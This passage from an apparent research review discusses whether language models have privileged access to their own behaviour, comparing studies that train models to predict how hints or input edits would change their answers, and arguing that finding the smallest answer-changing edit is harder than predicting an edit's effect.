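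Training the models to explain their behaviour in an open-ended report worked less well. Each report listed likely causes and the edits that supported them. In tests with hints, the larger model's accuracy at reporting whether a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus's 64%. The smaller model didn't improve. On the Reddit stories, it had learned to cite the user's opinion as a plausible cause, but it did so almost as often when the opinion hadn't changed the verdict (82% of cases) as when it had (84%).

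### Can a second model learn to make the same predictions?

A model could become better at predicting itself by learning patterns from the training examples. To test for privileged access, researchers train a second model on the same examples of the first model's behavior. If the first model still predicts itself better than the second model does, it may be using information that the examples don't contain.

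Karvonen and colleagues ran this test in both directions with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 23,944 examples for each trained model. The two models predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well, and the same was true of Llama's behaviour, so they found no evidence of privileged access.

The earlier results of Li and colleagues suggest the opposite, since trained Qwen beat trained Llama by 25 percentage points at predicting how a hint would affect Qwen. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), an older study, contains results of both kinds, so later papers describe it in different ways.

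In its main experiments, models predicted simple properties of their own short responses without writing any reasoning first. For example, a model might have to name the second character of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". After training, Llama 3.1 70B was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right about Llama 31.8% of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage can't be due to one model being better at the task.

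Binder and colleagues also retrained GPT-4o to behave differently without telling it how its behaviour had changed. The model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Later work similarly found that explanations can follow a model's behaviour as it drifts.

But the advantage disappeared when the models had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would influence them. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. This part of the study comes closest to predicting the effect of an edit, and it showed no privileged access. Papers that cite the study as evidence for privileged access are referring to the main experiments.

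The two studies of hints found opposite results, and Karvonen and colleagues say they don't know why their findings differ from those of Li and colleagues. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model facing more varied tasks needs more examples before any private information becomes useful. They say both studies used the same pair of models, but the earlier paper calls its second model Llama 3.1 8B, a name it uses elsewhere for the version without chat training, so the pairs may have differed.

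The form of the prediction may also matter. With a planted hint, Qwen could work out its other answer by ignoring the hint and answering the question again, whereas Llama had to guess what Qwen would answer, including its mistakes. Binder and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, in which a model internally simulates its response and then identifies the property it has to predict. This would be difficult for long responses, and their models did fail to predict the length of a response or the main character of a story they would write. Most of the behaviour that Karvonen and colleagues studied occurred in longer responses. However, this explanation doesn't account for the lack of an advantage on hints in the 2024 study.

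Even a consistent advantage would be open to interpretation. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another simply because the two models differ, for example in their training data.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave several models patterns of activations from inside Llama 3.1 8B and trained them to describe the kind of text that produced each pattern. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Since the predecessor did just as well as the model itself, the advantage in this case, at least, came from similarity to the model being explained and not from information only that model had. Training a close relative as the second model would make tests on hints more informative too.

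### Predicting the effect of an edit is easier than finding one

None of these studies had a trained model write a changed input and then gave that input back to the model to answer, so none retested what Mayne and colleagues and Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had measured. In the hint experiments, the researchers chose what to remove. In the tests of stated rules by Pres and colleagues, Google's Gemini wrote the new requests. The open-ended reports of Karvonen and colleagues come closest, because the models learned to propose edits, but the researchers judged the reports by whether they attributed the answer to the right hint or helped an observer, without testing the proposed edits.

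A model that predicts the effects of given edits fairly well could still be poor at finding the smallest edit that changes its answer. Suppose it considers edits from smallest to largest and judges each correctly 85% of the time, and that the first ten are too small to change its answer but the eleventh is large enough. To find the smallest sufficient edit, it must reject the first ten and accept the eleventh. If its errors are independent, it has a 0.85¹¹, or about 17%, chance of doing so. In most cases it would stop too early and propose an edit that doesn't work, which is also the usual error on the small tables.

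The real chance could be lower, because edits close to the decision boundary are probably the hardest to judge. The training on real conversations left out edits whose effect was between 15 and 50 points, which probably include many borderline cases. A model can learn that renaming both parameters of randomNum almost eliminates an error without learning how small a change to the names would be enough.

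The small tables would be a good test of whether the training helps, because researchers already have the model's decision for every possible house. They could train the model to predict its decisions on some of the houses, with extra examples near the decision boundary, and then ask it for the smallest change that would alter its decision on houses it hadn't seen in training. Training a second model on the same decisions would show whether any improvement depended on privileged access.
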